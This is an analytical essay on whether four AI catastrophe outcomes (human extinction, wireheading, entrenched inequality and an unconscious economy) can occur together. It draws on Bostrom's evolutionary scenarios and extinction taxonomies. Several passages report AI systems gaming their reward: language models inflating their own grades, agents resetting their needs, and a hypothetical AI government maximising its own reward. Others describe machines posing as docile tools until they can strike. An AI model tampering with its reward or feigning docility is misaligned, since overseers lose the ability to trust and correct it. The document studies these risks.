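# Whether AI catastrophe scenarios can coincide: extinction, wireheading, entrenched inequality and unconscious optimisation

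## The four outcomes and what it means for them to coincide

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers usually describe the possibilities as scenarios. In some, machines kill everyone. In others, a small class ends up owning everything, people sink into artificial bliss, or an automated economy runs on with nobody in it to enjoy the results. Whether more than one of these outcomes can come true depends on exactly what each requires, and people often use the names too loosely to tell.

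### The four outcomes

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, whatever other beings or machines do afterwards. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a path towards extinction in which nobody sets out to kill humanity. Robots take over nearly all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Using land for solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, so farming shrinks, food runs short, and most of the remaining people starve. This scenario falls slightly short of extinction in the strict sense, since not everyone starves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strict sense, in which a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors is not extinction, and a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct.

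"Wireheading" has two meanings. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 story about people who send current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Human wireheading, as a future for humanity, means that people live mainly by direct or artificial stimulation of pleasure, cut off from other pursuits. Automated systems would feed and house them. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with a lever that stimulates a reward pathway in the brain may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. In 1963 Robert Heath's group at Tulane University published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He worked the electrodes with a lever and a button, while the researchers kept changing which ones the controls activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this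 as a clear case of mind control. The animal results show how strong the pull of stimulation can be, but none of these experiments shows that people at large would choose such a life.

Machine wireheading is a technical failure in which an AI system secures its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal was meant to measure. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish it from the wider class of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly chosen measure, because a wireheading system interferes with the measurement itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, produced a clear case with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward). The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three artificial "needs" that built up over time, and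 relieving a need earned reward. Without any shortcut, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, they learned it in 2 of 80. Yet the reward did not favour giving up. An agent could earn at most 0.75 in an episode without reaching the goal, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more.

This result doesn't require the agents to feel pleasure, or anything else. Human wireheading is a way of living, whereas machine wireheading is a fault in a system, and it matters on the scale of the other outcomes only if a great deal depends on that system. The fault also doesn't always stop the system from doing its task. When Africa and Ting let small language models set their own grades, one raised its reward on a summarising task to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was near 0.05. Another inflated its grades on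 arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the sums right.

Entrenched inequality is a gap in wealth and power that those on the losing side can no longer reverse. The current picture of it is the "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* notes that people in Silicon Valley have adopted an older word, "underclass", for the result of mass unemployment caused by AI. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an overclass that controls the vast majority of resources and holds most of the political power. In his scenario, human labour has lost its value, so people can no longer rise through work as they usually did. Barak doubts that this could last in a working democracy, where most voters would be on the losing side. If he is right, a wealth gap becomes entrenched only when the wealthy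 also gain political power.

Unconscious optimisation means that capable systems pursue goals and run an economy without experiencing anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a rich and technically advanced society, full of structures more intelligent than anything alive today, that contains no being whose welfare matters morally. He called it "an uninhabited society". In his view, the loss would be that nobody exists to benefit, not that machines have replaced biological humans, since conscious machines could have lives worth caring about. This is the extreme case, because unconscious systems could also run an economy in which people go on living and at least some of them benefit.

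### Trajectories, catastrophes and permanence

A trajectory is one complete possible course of history from now on. Several outcomes may occur in the same trajectory, just as a person may have several illnesses in one lifetime.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This wording leaves room for successors, since Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist if humans died out and conscious machines flourished after them. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end the prospects they care about, and they accept that anyone who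 counts successors would have to revise the classification. The other outcomes qualify only if they are widespread and lasting enough. Wireheading confined to one town would not qualify, but irreversible wireheading of the whole species would, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

In a related outcome, disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that they might remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines counts as disempowerment only if people cannot take them back. The loss may come without any dramatic event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines scenarios in which human influence over key social systems erodes step by step as AI systems overtake human experts. Disempowerment differs from entrenched inequality, in which some people still hold power and the rest cannot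 get it back.

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a system cannot leave once it has entered. Extinction is the clearest example, at least if nobody can recreate the species. The claim that wireheading, inequality or disempowerment would be permanent needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation's failure to recover from collapse by a given date does not prove that it never will.

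### Three senses of "coincide"

Two outcomes may hold at the same time, for example if a small group owned all the machines and everyone else was wireheaded. They may also occur one after another, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where humans are a poor and politically weak minority for some years before they starve.

The outcomes may also share a cause. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the sudden extinctions and once among the futures in which something survives but realises very little of what was possible. A shared cause does not guarantee that both outcomes occur in the same trajectory, since the superintelligence might kill everyone immediately and so never rule over anybody. The risks still coincide, because a single development raises the chance of both outcomes even if only one of them happens.

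Two outcomes that cannot exist at the same time can still occur in the same trajectory. A wealth gap between people cannot exist once there are no people, but it can precede their extinction and even help cause it. The claim that inequality and extinction "cannot go together" is therefore true only if it means that they cannot exist at the same time.

Two outcomes are mutually exclusive if they cannot both occur in one trajectory. If they are not exclusive, at least one possible trajectory contains both, but that trajectory may be extremely improbable. So an argument that wireheading is compatible with later extinction is not by itself a reason to expect both.

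Two outcomes are independent if learning that one occurs does not change the probability of the other. Suppose each of two outcomes has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of getting both is zero if they are exclusive, 1 per cent if they are independent, and 10 per cent if they always occur together. Dependence is the degree to which one outcome makes another more or less likely. Exclusive outcomes are strongly dependent, though people sometimes use "exclusive" and "independent" as if both meant "unconnected". In this example, learning that one exclusive outcome has occurred cuts the other's chance from 10 per cent to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki treat exclusivity and independence as separate properties when they write that two routes to ruin, one through sudden catastrophe and the other through gradual loss of agency, "need not be independent, mutually exclusive, or equally likely".

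### Why lists of scenarios look exclusive

Trajectories are mutually exclusive by definition, because history takes only one course. Much of the confusion comes from mistaking the name of an outcome for the name of a trajectory, which is easy to do when outcomes appear in a numbered list with catchy titles.

*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023), the best-known list of this kind, takes its form from a list in complexity theory whose items really are mutually exclusive. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, with names like Algorithmica and Cryptomania, that correspond to different answers to the P versus NP problem (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) and to the main open questions of cryptography. The answers are mathematical facts, so exactly one of his worlds is ours. *Five Worlds of AI* describes five futures instead.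 In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls. In Futurama, AI brings a large but manageable revolution. In AI-Dystopia, it enriches a tiny elite and entrenches existing inequalities. In Singularia, superhuman machines treat people kindly, and in Paperclipalypse, such machines cause human extinction.

Aaronson and Barak noted that the analogy breaks down here, because Impagliazzo's worlds were exclusive and theirs are not. Humanity, they said, may end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. They allow that some people might call a given future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, which could not happen if the names referred to separate courses of events. In Paperclipalypse, the machines may pose as docile tools, as in Futurama, until they are ready to strike, so a single trajectory can look like one world for years and end as another. When the physicist John Preskill asked in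 the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one feels about being a cyborg.

The categories in a list can be mutually exclusive only because of a rule for classifying cases. Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-caused mass killing by whether it was unintended or intended by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They note that these categories cover every case but can overlap. Assigning each case to the first category that fits makes them exclusive. A war that a government starts and an AI system deliberately finishes would then go under states, although the AI's part in it is just as real. The rule is harmless unless someone concludes from it that the outcomes themselves cannot coincide. Bostrom, for example, suggested estimating humanity's chances by adding the probabilities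 of the various disasters and subtracting the total from one, which gives the right answer only if no two of them can occur in the same trajectory.

By 2026 Barak had stopped sorting AI futures into separate worlds. He now describes "non-mutually-exclusive" families of bad scenarios, including misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. He adds a catch-all, the "hot mess", in which many factors cause the damage together and no single one explains it. He guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will happen this way. That guess doesn't fit a scheme that allows only one disaster per future.

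### Four questions whose answers combine

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future more carefully, by its state in three respects: biological survival, civilisational capacity (the organisation, technology and institutions that a viable human future needs) and meaningful human agency. They write these as a triple (*S*, *C*, *H*), where *H* runs from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence. The entries share no common scale, so they should not be added into a score. A large, healthy population with no say over its future would have high *S* and *C* but an *H* of 0. After a terrible war, the few survivors might still be able to rebuild and govern themselves.

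Each heading corresponds to a possible permanent loss: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. These endpoints, the two authors write, "may overlap, but they are not equivalent". Extinction, for example, also ends human influence. The triple alone cannot show that any loss is permanent, because two societies in the same state today may have very different chances of recovery.

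The triple is a little too coarse for the four outcomes. It has no entry for experience, so it does not distinguish a society of wireheads from a society of poets with the same institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence is spread among people. But the method still applies, in that each outcome settles one question about a future and leaves others open.

| Outcome | Question it settles | Some questions it leaves open |
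|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Who is alive? | Do machines carry on, and do they feel anything? |
| Entrenched inequality | Which people hold wealth and power? | How do the rest spend their lives? |
| Human wireheading | What do people experience? | Who owns the equipment, and who can switch it off? |
| Unconscious optimisation | Do the systems that run the economy feel anything? | Are there still people, and do they share in the proceeds? |

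In Heath's experiment, the patient pressed the lever, but the researchers decided what it did. A society could be arranged in the same way, with most people wireheaded and a few in control. If the systems that ran it felt nothing, three of the four outcomes would coincide: wireheading, entrenched inequality and unconscious optimisation.

The questions are not fully independent, however. If no one survives, there can be no inequality between people and no human wireheading from then on. Both could still occur before extinction, and extinction doesn't determine whether the machines feel anything.

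## Which outcomes can hold at the same time, and which only one after another

The four outcomes form six pairs, and for most pairs the definitions alone show whether both outcomes can hold at the same time. In general morphological analysis, a method for building scenarios, users list the possible values of each variable, write out every combination, and strike out any that contains an incompatible pair. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) gives three grounds for striking out a pair: the two values contradict each other, they are highly unlikely to occur together in practice, or the pair breaches some norm. If the question is just what could happen, only contradiction counts, because an improbable pair is still possible.

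### The six pairs

| Pair | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and wireheading | Depends on the definition | Human wireheading needs living people, so the two can only occur in sequence. Machine wireheading needs only a machine, so it can hold at the same time as extinction. |
| Extinction and entrenched inequality | Compatible only in sequence | A gap between people needs at least two of them. |
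| Extinction and unconscious optimisation | Compatible at once | Machines can run an economy with nobody alive. |
| Wireheading and entrenched inequality | Compatible at once | Some people can own the equipment while others use it. |
| Wireheading and unconscious optimisation | Compatible at once | The users feel pleasure, and the machines that feed them need not feel anything. |
| Entrenched inequality and unconscious optimisation | Compatible at once | A few people can own machines that feel nothing. |

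Extinction here means the state that follows the last death. The philosopher Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition it ends in. The process may take centuries, during which some people can be rich and others poor, and any number can be wireheaded. Inequality and wireheading can therefore exist while humanity is dying out, but not after it is extinct.

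Machine wireheading could happen before, during or after human extinction, and it can continue once no humans are left. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI that acts as a world government, finds a way to maximise its own reward, and stops doing useful work. The robots, vehicles and medical implants it controls would probably halt or malfunction. Wireheading is harder to combine with unconscious optimisation, because a system that has halted no longer runs an economy. The two coincide only if the faulty system keeps working, as one of Africa and Ting's models did, or if other machines carry on without it.

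The word "wireheading" is used for both animals and machines, which makes it easy to misjudge whether wireheading can coincide with extinction. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* describes a game-playing program that two researchers trained in 2016. The program earned reward for picking up items along a racecourse, and it learned to skid in endless circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Some AI researchers call this wireheading, though by Africa and Ting's stricter usage it was only reward hacking. In the looser sense, wireheading does not require a creature that enjoys it, so it need not end when the last such creature dies. A reader who pictures a rat with a lever may assume otherwise. Checking pairs is a good way to expose such ambiguities, which Ritchey made one of its two purposes in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological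 Modelling* (2015), along with weeding out incompatible pairs.

Wireheading and entrenched inequality can hold at the same time, but wireheaded voters' contentment does not by itself entrench inequality. Inequality is entrenched when voters would fail if they tried to take back the owners' wealth. If wireheaded voters could still take it back but don't care to, the inequality is lasting but not yet entrenched.

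The conclusions about unconscious optimisation change only in its extreme form, Bostrom's "uninhabited society", which contains no one whose welfare matters morally. If the welfare of any living, feeling person matters, neither human wireheading nor human inequality can exist alongside it. It also implies human extinction, unless some people survive with no prospect of consciousness.

At any given moment, each of the four outcomes either holds or doesn't, which gives 16 combinations. If wireheading means the wireheading of humans, extinction excludes both wireheading and inequality, which rules out six combinations and leaves ten. The one with the most outcomes combines wireheading, inequality and unconscious optimisation among living people. The definitions alone therefore rule out relatively few combinations. Ritchey says that checking for inconsistent pairs can remove 90 or even 99 per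 cent of the combinations in a typical problem, though he also removes pairs for being improbable.

### How the kind of extinction changes the verdicts

The discussion so far uses the biological definition of human extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes at least six types of extinction and identifies terminal, final and normative extinction as the ones that matter for AI. Torres uses these distinctions to criticise some of the technologists who warn about extinction, arguing that these technologists would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if suitable successors took over. The distinctions are useful even if that criticism is unfair.

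In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. A machine civilisation might one day recreate people from genetic records, so wireheading or inequality could follow a non-terminal extinction as well as precede it. Terminal extinction rules out such a revival, so human wireheading and inequality must begin before it or not at all. Unconscious optimisation can begin at any point. This leaves eight of the 24 orders in which the four outcomes could begin.

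Final extinction is terminal extinction without successors. It therefore entails terminal extinction, as Torres points out in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, but the reverse does not hold. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including an AI that killed us. Under this definition, extinction and unconscious optimisation can no longer hold at the same time, because final extinction has not happened as long as an automated economy outlives humanity. The two can still occur in sequence if the machines run the economy for a time and break down while people are alive, and the people later die out and leave nothing behind. The same change applies to machine wireheading, because even an AI that only collects reward is a successor while it exists.

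An automated economy that keeps running for ten years after humans die out and then fails is harder to classify. Torres's definition depends on whether humanity leaves successors behind, which suggests that final extinction never occurs in this case. On a looser reading, it occurs when the last machine stops.

Normative extinction occurs when humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's main example is a population of intelligent machines that cannot be conscious. An AI that kills everyone and then makes nothing but paperclips would cause terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction. If consciousness is the required attribute, human extinction followed by an unconscious economy is normative extinction, so a list with separate entries for human extinction, an unconscious economy and normative extinction would describe the same future three times.

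Whether wireheading and normative extinction can hold at the same time depends on what a person thinks humanity's successors ought to have. Suppose that conscious machines replace all humans and spend their whole existence in artificial pleasure. Someone who asks only that successors be conscious would see wireheading without normative extinction, but someone who also asks for curiosity or achievement would see both at once, with the machines as the wireheads.

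Uploads complicate the table further. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. Turchin and Denkenberger think uploads would be likely to start wireheading, since they would have more direct access to their own reward function. If every biological human had died but uploads of them lived on in bliss, terminal extinction would coincide with something very like human wireheading, and there could be rich and poor uploads too. This description counts only biological humans when judging extinction, but includes uploads when judging wireheading and inequality. The contradiction in the table returns if the same definition is used for all three, because either uploads are human and humans are not extinct, or uploads are not human and no humans are wireheading.

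"Humanity" can also end before the last human dies. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, defines it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, if every life became wretched, or if a catastrophe left one couple who could barely feed themselves. Finneron-Burns does not discuss wireheading, but people who did nothing except stimulate their own brains would have little use for reason or culture, and they would lack the relationships and achievement that Finneron-Burns counts as part of flourishing. Universal wireheading would then end humanity while billions of people were still alive, so the two outcomes could hold at the same time instead of only one after the other. A hedonist, who thinks a good life consists of pleasure, would not accept this conclusion.

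Bostrom's definition moves the boundary the other way, because it leaves room for machine successors. Both definitions capture something people care about, but neither makes "extinction" mean that no people are alive. The biological definition does, so it is better for working out which outcomes can overlap. The loss of flourishing or consciousness can then be named separately.

### One trajectory that contains all four

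Even if every pair of outcomes is compatible, all four together may not be. A bench with two seats can hold any two of three friends, but not all three. Showing that the four outcomes fit into one trajectory therefore requires a single story that includes all of them. The dates in the story below are invented.

| Year | What happens | Outcomes that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | AI systems do nearly all paid work. A few thousand families own them, and automated courts and police protect their ownership against everyone else. The systems feel nothing. | Entrenched inequality, unconscious optimisation |
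| 2070 | The owners give everyone else food, housing and a safe brain implant. Most people now live mainly for artificial pleasure and have few children. | Entrenched inequality, unconscious optimisation, human wireheading |
| 2150 | The owners' heirs take up the implants too. Software manages their estates. They keep the right to give it orders but seldom do. | The same three |
| 2550 | The last people die. The machines go on mining, building and trading with one another. | Human extinction, unconscious optimisation |

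The gap before 2550 is long because a population of 8 billion that shrank to a quarter of its size every 30 years would take 16 such steps, or 480 years, to fall to about two people. If births stopped altogether, extinction would take little more than one long lifetime.

All four outcomes occur in this trajectory, but never all at once. Wireheading, entrenched inequality and unconscious optimisation hold together for almost five centuries, until the extinction of 2550 ends the first two. That extinction is terminal if nobody ever recreates the species, and normative for anyone who thinks that successors should be conscious, but it is not final, because the machines remain. Finneron-Burns's definition would put the end of humanity much earlier, perhaps soon after 2150, when even the owners have given up other pursuits. The trajectory also includes disempowerment if the software at some point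 stops following the heirs' instructions, even if nobody's daily life changes.

The story contains no contradiction, which is enough to show that the four outcomes are not mutually exclusive. It does not show how likely the combination is. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) similarly starts with a large set of scenarios for Earth's long-term future, checks them for consistency, and merges similar ones into a final set of ten. If those ten describe different complete futures, their probabilities average at most 10 per cent, and some may be close to zero even though all ten passed the check.

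Suppose that the four-outcome trajectory needs five developments. If each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole trajectory has a 59 per cent chance. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the whole trajectory has a 0.001 per cent chance. The definitions of the four outcomes are equally consistent with either probability. Specifying exact dates lowers the probability further, because it excludes the same developments happening in other years.

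### The steps that need causes

Moving from "possible" to "likely" takes evidence about causes, and it takes it at each step. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Evidence that AI will put people out of work, for example, would make the start of the story more believable and leave the extinction in 2550 almost untouched. The trajectory makes five claims that its consistency cannot support:

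1. Ownership stays fixed for centuries. Barak expects voters to undo extreme inequality as long as democracy lasts, so the story has to explain why democracy fails. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he describes one way it might: a government could replace officials with AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if it told them to go after its opponents.

2. Most people take up artificial pleasure and stay with it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect mass unemployment and a basic income to feed a pleasure industry, which would tie this step to the one before. But they also observe that most people never try opiates, even when they know about them and could get them. Pleasures compete, too, and most people would rather have a varied life than press one button.

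3. Nobody keeps having enough children. This is probably the weakest step. Turchin and Denkenberger think that widespread wireheading could contribute to a collapse but is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. They also expect natural selection to favour people who resist. One person in a million, out of 8 billion, makes 8,000 people. A community of that size that refused the implants and kept up its numbers would be enough to prevent the extinction, so something would have to stop every such community for 480 years.

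4. The machines keep the economy going without people. They have to repair themselves, find energy and avoid the fate of the AI government that maximises its own reward and halts. They also need some reason to go on producing when there are no human customers. Competition among the machines is one candidate, and it drives Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios.

5. The machines never become conscious. Their output could not establish this. Torres asks the reader to imagine a second world exactly like ours, in which people do experiments, write poetry and drink in bars but have no experiences whatever. If such a world is possible, a complete record of what the machines made and traded after 2550 would not reveal whether any of them felt anything. This step therefore needs a theory of which systems are conscious, as well as an account of why the unconscious ones would prevail.

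## How competition could leave a working economy with no conscious minds

Bostrom explains how competition could lead unconscious systems to prevail. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two scenarios in which life keeps growing more complex and productive while the things people value disappear from it. Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out. He is criticizing what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has already produced minds, language and rising incomes.

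### From copied minds to an uninhabited society

The first scenario starts with uploaded minds. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy needs no childhood, so Bostrom thinks the population could double within days. At one doubling a week, a single upload would become more than eight billion after 33 weeks. No economy could keep growing that fast, even if it expanded through space at the speed of light. Average income would therefore fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they run on. Thomas Malthus predicted much the same for workers two centuries ago. In Bostrom's account, people have escaped this so far because they reproduce slowly and mostly want fewer children than they could have. Neither limit would last among uploads, because they can copy themselves quickly and those that like doing so would soon outnumber those that don't.

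Meanwhile, engineers learn to isolate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that rarely needs arithmetic can rent a specialist module instead of maintaining its own. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an "executive" module that reads the upload's goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards standard parts.

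Some uploads would rather do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. People can keep up such hobbies in a rich society, but not where everyone lives at subsistence. Even a tiny handicap would eventually make these uploads rare. If uploads that outsource their thinking start as 1 per cent of the population and leave 1 per cent more copies than the others in each round of copying, they will make up 99 per cent after about 924 rounds, or less than 18 years at one round a week.

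This leaves a complex network of modules trading services with one another. Bostrom compares it to corporations and states, which are also highly complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel. A network of modules might be like a corporation without any staff, and so be what he calls an "uninhabited society".

The last step is weaker than the others because Bostrom only asks readers to imagine that the modules, and the networks they form, would lack experience. Copying, poverty and outsourcing explain only why whole, human-like minds might vanish.

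### Conscious drudgery, and the remedy for both scenarios

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything they enjoy. Humour, games, art, friendship and parenting helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not help in future. The fittest worker might be one that does nothing but drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This scenario differs from unconscious optimisation because the workers still have experiences. They might not be unhappy, since a mind designed to love its work would need no more resources to run than one that hated it, and might work better. Even so, much of the variety in their lives would be gone.

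Bostrom sees two ways to prevent such outcomes. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from arising, which he thinks is hopeless. Some people alive today would gladly upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure, and learning or new combinations of modules would produce others like them. The second is to change the financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the largest gains.

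A free market would probably not eliminate conscious minds by itself. But more productive unconscious systems might rob the conscious ones or win over the legislature. Uploads that cherish art and friendship might have descendants that don't. And if a million people all want conscious beings to exist in the far future, each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

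One country acting alone would fail too, because its taxes would make it poorer than rivals that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a shared moral code that enforces itself. He concedes that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

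He also considers whether conscious agents could survive an all-out struggle for resources without a singleton. They might if they could permanently bind themselves to the coalition that eventually won. But that coalition would then effectively be a singleton, and it would have taken a war to create it.

### Who is left in each version

People who worry about an economy without consciousness may have any of three futures in mind.

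| Version | Are there still people? | Do the systems feel anything? | Which outcomes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious systems replace humans | No | No | Extinction and unconscious optimisation |
| Unconscious systems run an economy in which humans survive | Yes | No | Unconscious optimisation |
| Conscious successors replace humans | No | Yes | Extinction |

Extinction and unconscious optimisation coincide only if unconscious systems replace humans. Anyone who thinks our successors ought to be conscious would also count this as normative extinction. The philosopher David Chalmers described something similar in Smithsonian magazine's *What Will Our Society Look Like When Artificial Intelligence Is Everywhere?* (2018), saying that a world taken over by unconscious robots would be about as bleak as he could imagine.

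Bostrom distinguishes two ways that beings who care about more than output could be outcompeted. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on indefinitely, without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. He calls even the milder result a disaster because of the opportunities it wastes, but it is not extinction, so his argument does not lead directly to an economy with no conscious minds.

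He also allows that unconscious systems could benefit people. If unconscious robots cut conscious beings' share of resources from 100 per cent to 10 but multiply the total by a hundred, the conscious beings are ten times richer. Unconscious workers under firm human control are just machinery, but the danger grows when they hold resources of their own, especially if they settle new territory faster than anyone else can.

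The combined outcome requires AI systems that feel nothing and that take what people need to live. An AI system could pursue a harmful goal with or without feelings, according to an article in Scientific American, but the two conditions may still be related. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Forty-six per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 25 per cent disagreed. If the 46 per cent are right, human extinction is somewhat more likely to leave conscious successors than it would be if danger and consciousness were unrelated.

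### Would competition remove consciousness?

Selection removes traits that use resources without bringing enough benefit, and consciousness might be such a trait. It might instead be useful, or a by-product of something useful, and in either case competition would tend to preserve it.

Many AI researchers seem to think that machines can do human-level work without subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked which jobs an AI system could do at human level only if it had such experience. Most of the public thought that being a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books required it. There was no listed ability that a majority of the researchers thought required it. These are opinions about what is possible, and they don't show whether a system without experience would be cheaper to run.

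In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect general intelligence and consciousness to go together. A generally intelligent system has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, imagine alternatives, and judge whether its current approach is working. That takes a model of the world, a model of itself and some ability to monitor its own thinking, which several theories of consciousness treat as signs of experience. They acknowledge that the overlap may be an artefact, because researchers chose these signs by looking at clever animals. The argument also has limited force against Bostrom's scenario, because a module that only does arithmetic seldom meets unfamiliar situations, and only the network as a whole would need general intelligence.

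Whether modules would outcompete whole minds is also uncertain. Bostrom grants that if a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, and both need a matching executive module, the most efficient unit may be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to be confident of this, since the human mind's design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic found that a language model keeps a small set of internal representations that many of its other processes draw on. The set has limited capacity, and an ambiguous input tends to settle into one reading all at once. Chandaria and colleagues regard this as a partial example of the "global workspace" that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. This organisation arose in training, which suggests that pressure to perform well can produce mind-like organisation even on computer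 chips. But the models learned from human writing, and nobody has yet made them compete for survival at subsistence level, so the result is only indirect evidence about which systems would survive that competition.

Some forms of play and display might also survive if future minds had to prove their quality. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a fit bird can sustain one, and people may dance, joke and write poetry partly to show what they are capable of. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve such activities. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better proof with fewer resources, much as a lender today prefers bank statements to a Rolex. And some displays aren't worth saving, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities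 of their own wealth.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, accepts most of the argument. He thinks that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves must strip away love, art, hobbies and everything else that isn't maximally productive. His title comes from Bostrom's later description of the result as "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander suggests, hopefully, that minds might reappear on a larger scale. An economy of tiny agents acting on reflex could work like a kind of physics, in which patterns form, copy themselves and evolve, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. Those patterns might eventually become intelligent creatures who mistook the economy for the laws of nature. Alexander calls the second half of the essay "total crackpottery". The idea is coherent, and it exposes a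 gap in Bostrom's scenario, because showing that no module is conscious does not show that nothing built out of modules is. But it gives no reason to think that such creatures are likely, and they would not help the people the economy had already replaced.

A more practical reply is that unconscious copies might spread slowly enough to be stopped. This could happen if consciousness disappears in one identifiable step, people agree which copies lack it, and those copies have only a slight advantage. With the 1 per cent advantage used earlier, unconscious copies would need about 241 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent. At one round a week, that is more than four and a half years, and fast-running uploads would experience it as much longer. The uploads could tolerate a few violations and act when the numbers rose. Restrictions are also easier to agree on when complying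 means giving up little.

The reply fails if any of its assumptions is false. A mind might give up a millionth of itself at a time, each time in exchange for more of what remains, without ever taking a step that anyone would think to forbid. Inspecting all the world's software could be impossible. And if uploading itself ends consciousness, the unconscious copies would be competing with biological humans and could far outbreed them.

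### What scientists know about consciousness in AI systems

Whether uploading would preserve consciousness depends on what consciousness is, which researchers dispute. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two simulations. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Running the right program would be enough for consciousness if consciousness is like calculation, but not if it is like a hurricane.

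Global workspace theory, on its usual reading, allows for conscious software. It holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many specialised processes at once, which software could do. Higher-order theories, which base consciousness on a system's awareness of its own states, also allow for conscious software. Integrated information theory instead considers how the physical parts of a system constrain one another, and ordinary computer chips score poorly by that standard. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, ties consciousness to being alive. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on present trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

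These theories imply different versions of Bostrom's first scenario. On global workspace theory, uploads start out conscious but risk losing consciousness later, when outsourcing breaks up the workspace. On Seth's view, an upload without anything like a living body was probably never conscious. If so, the economy would have no conscious minds as soon as uploads and other machines had replaced people, even if competition had not changed the uploads at all.

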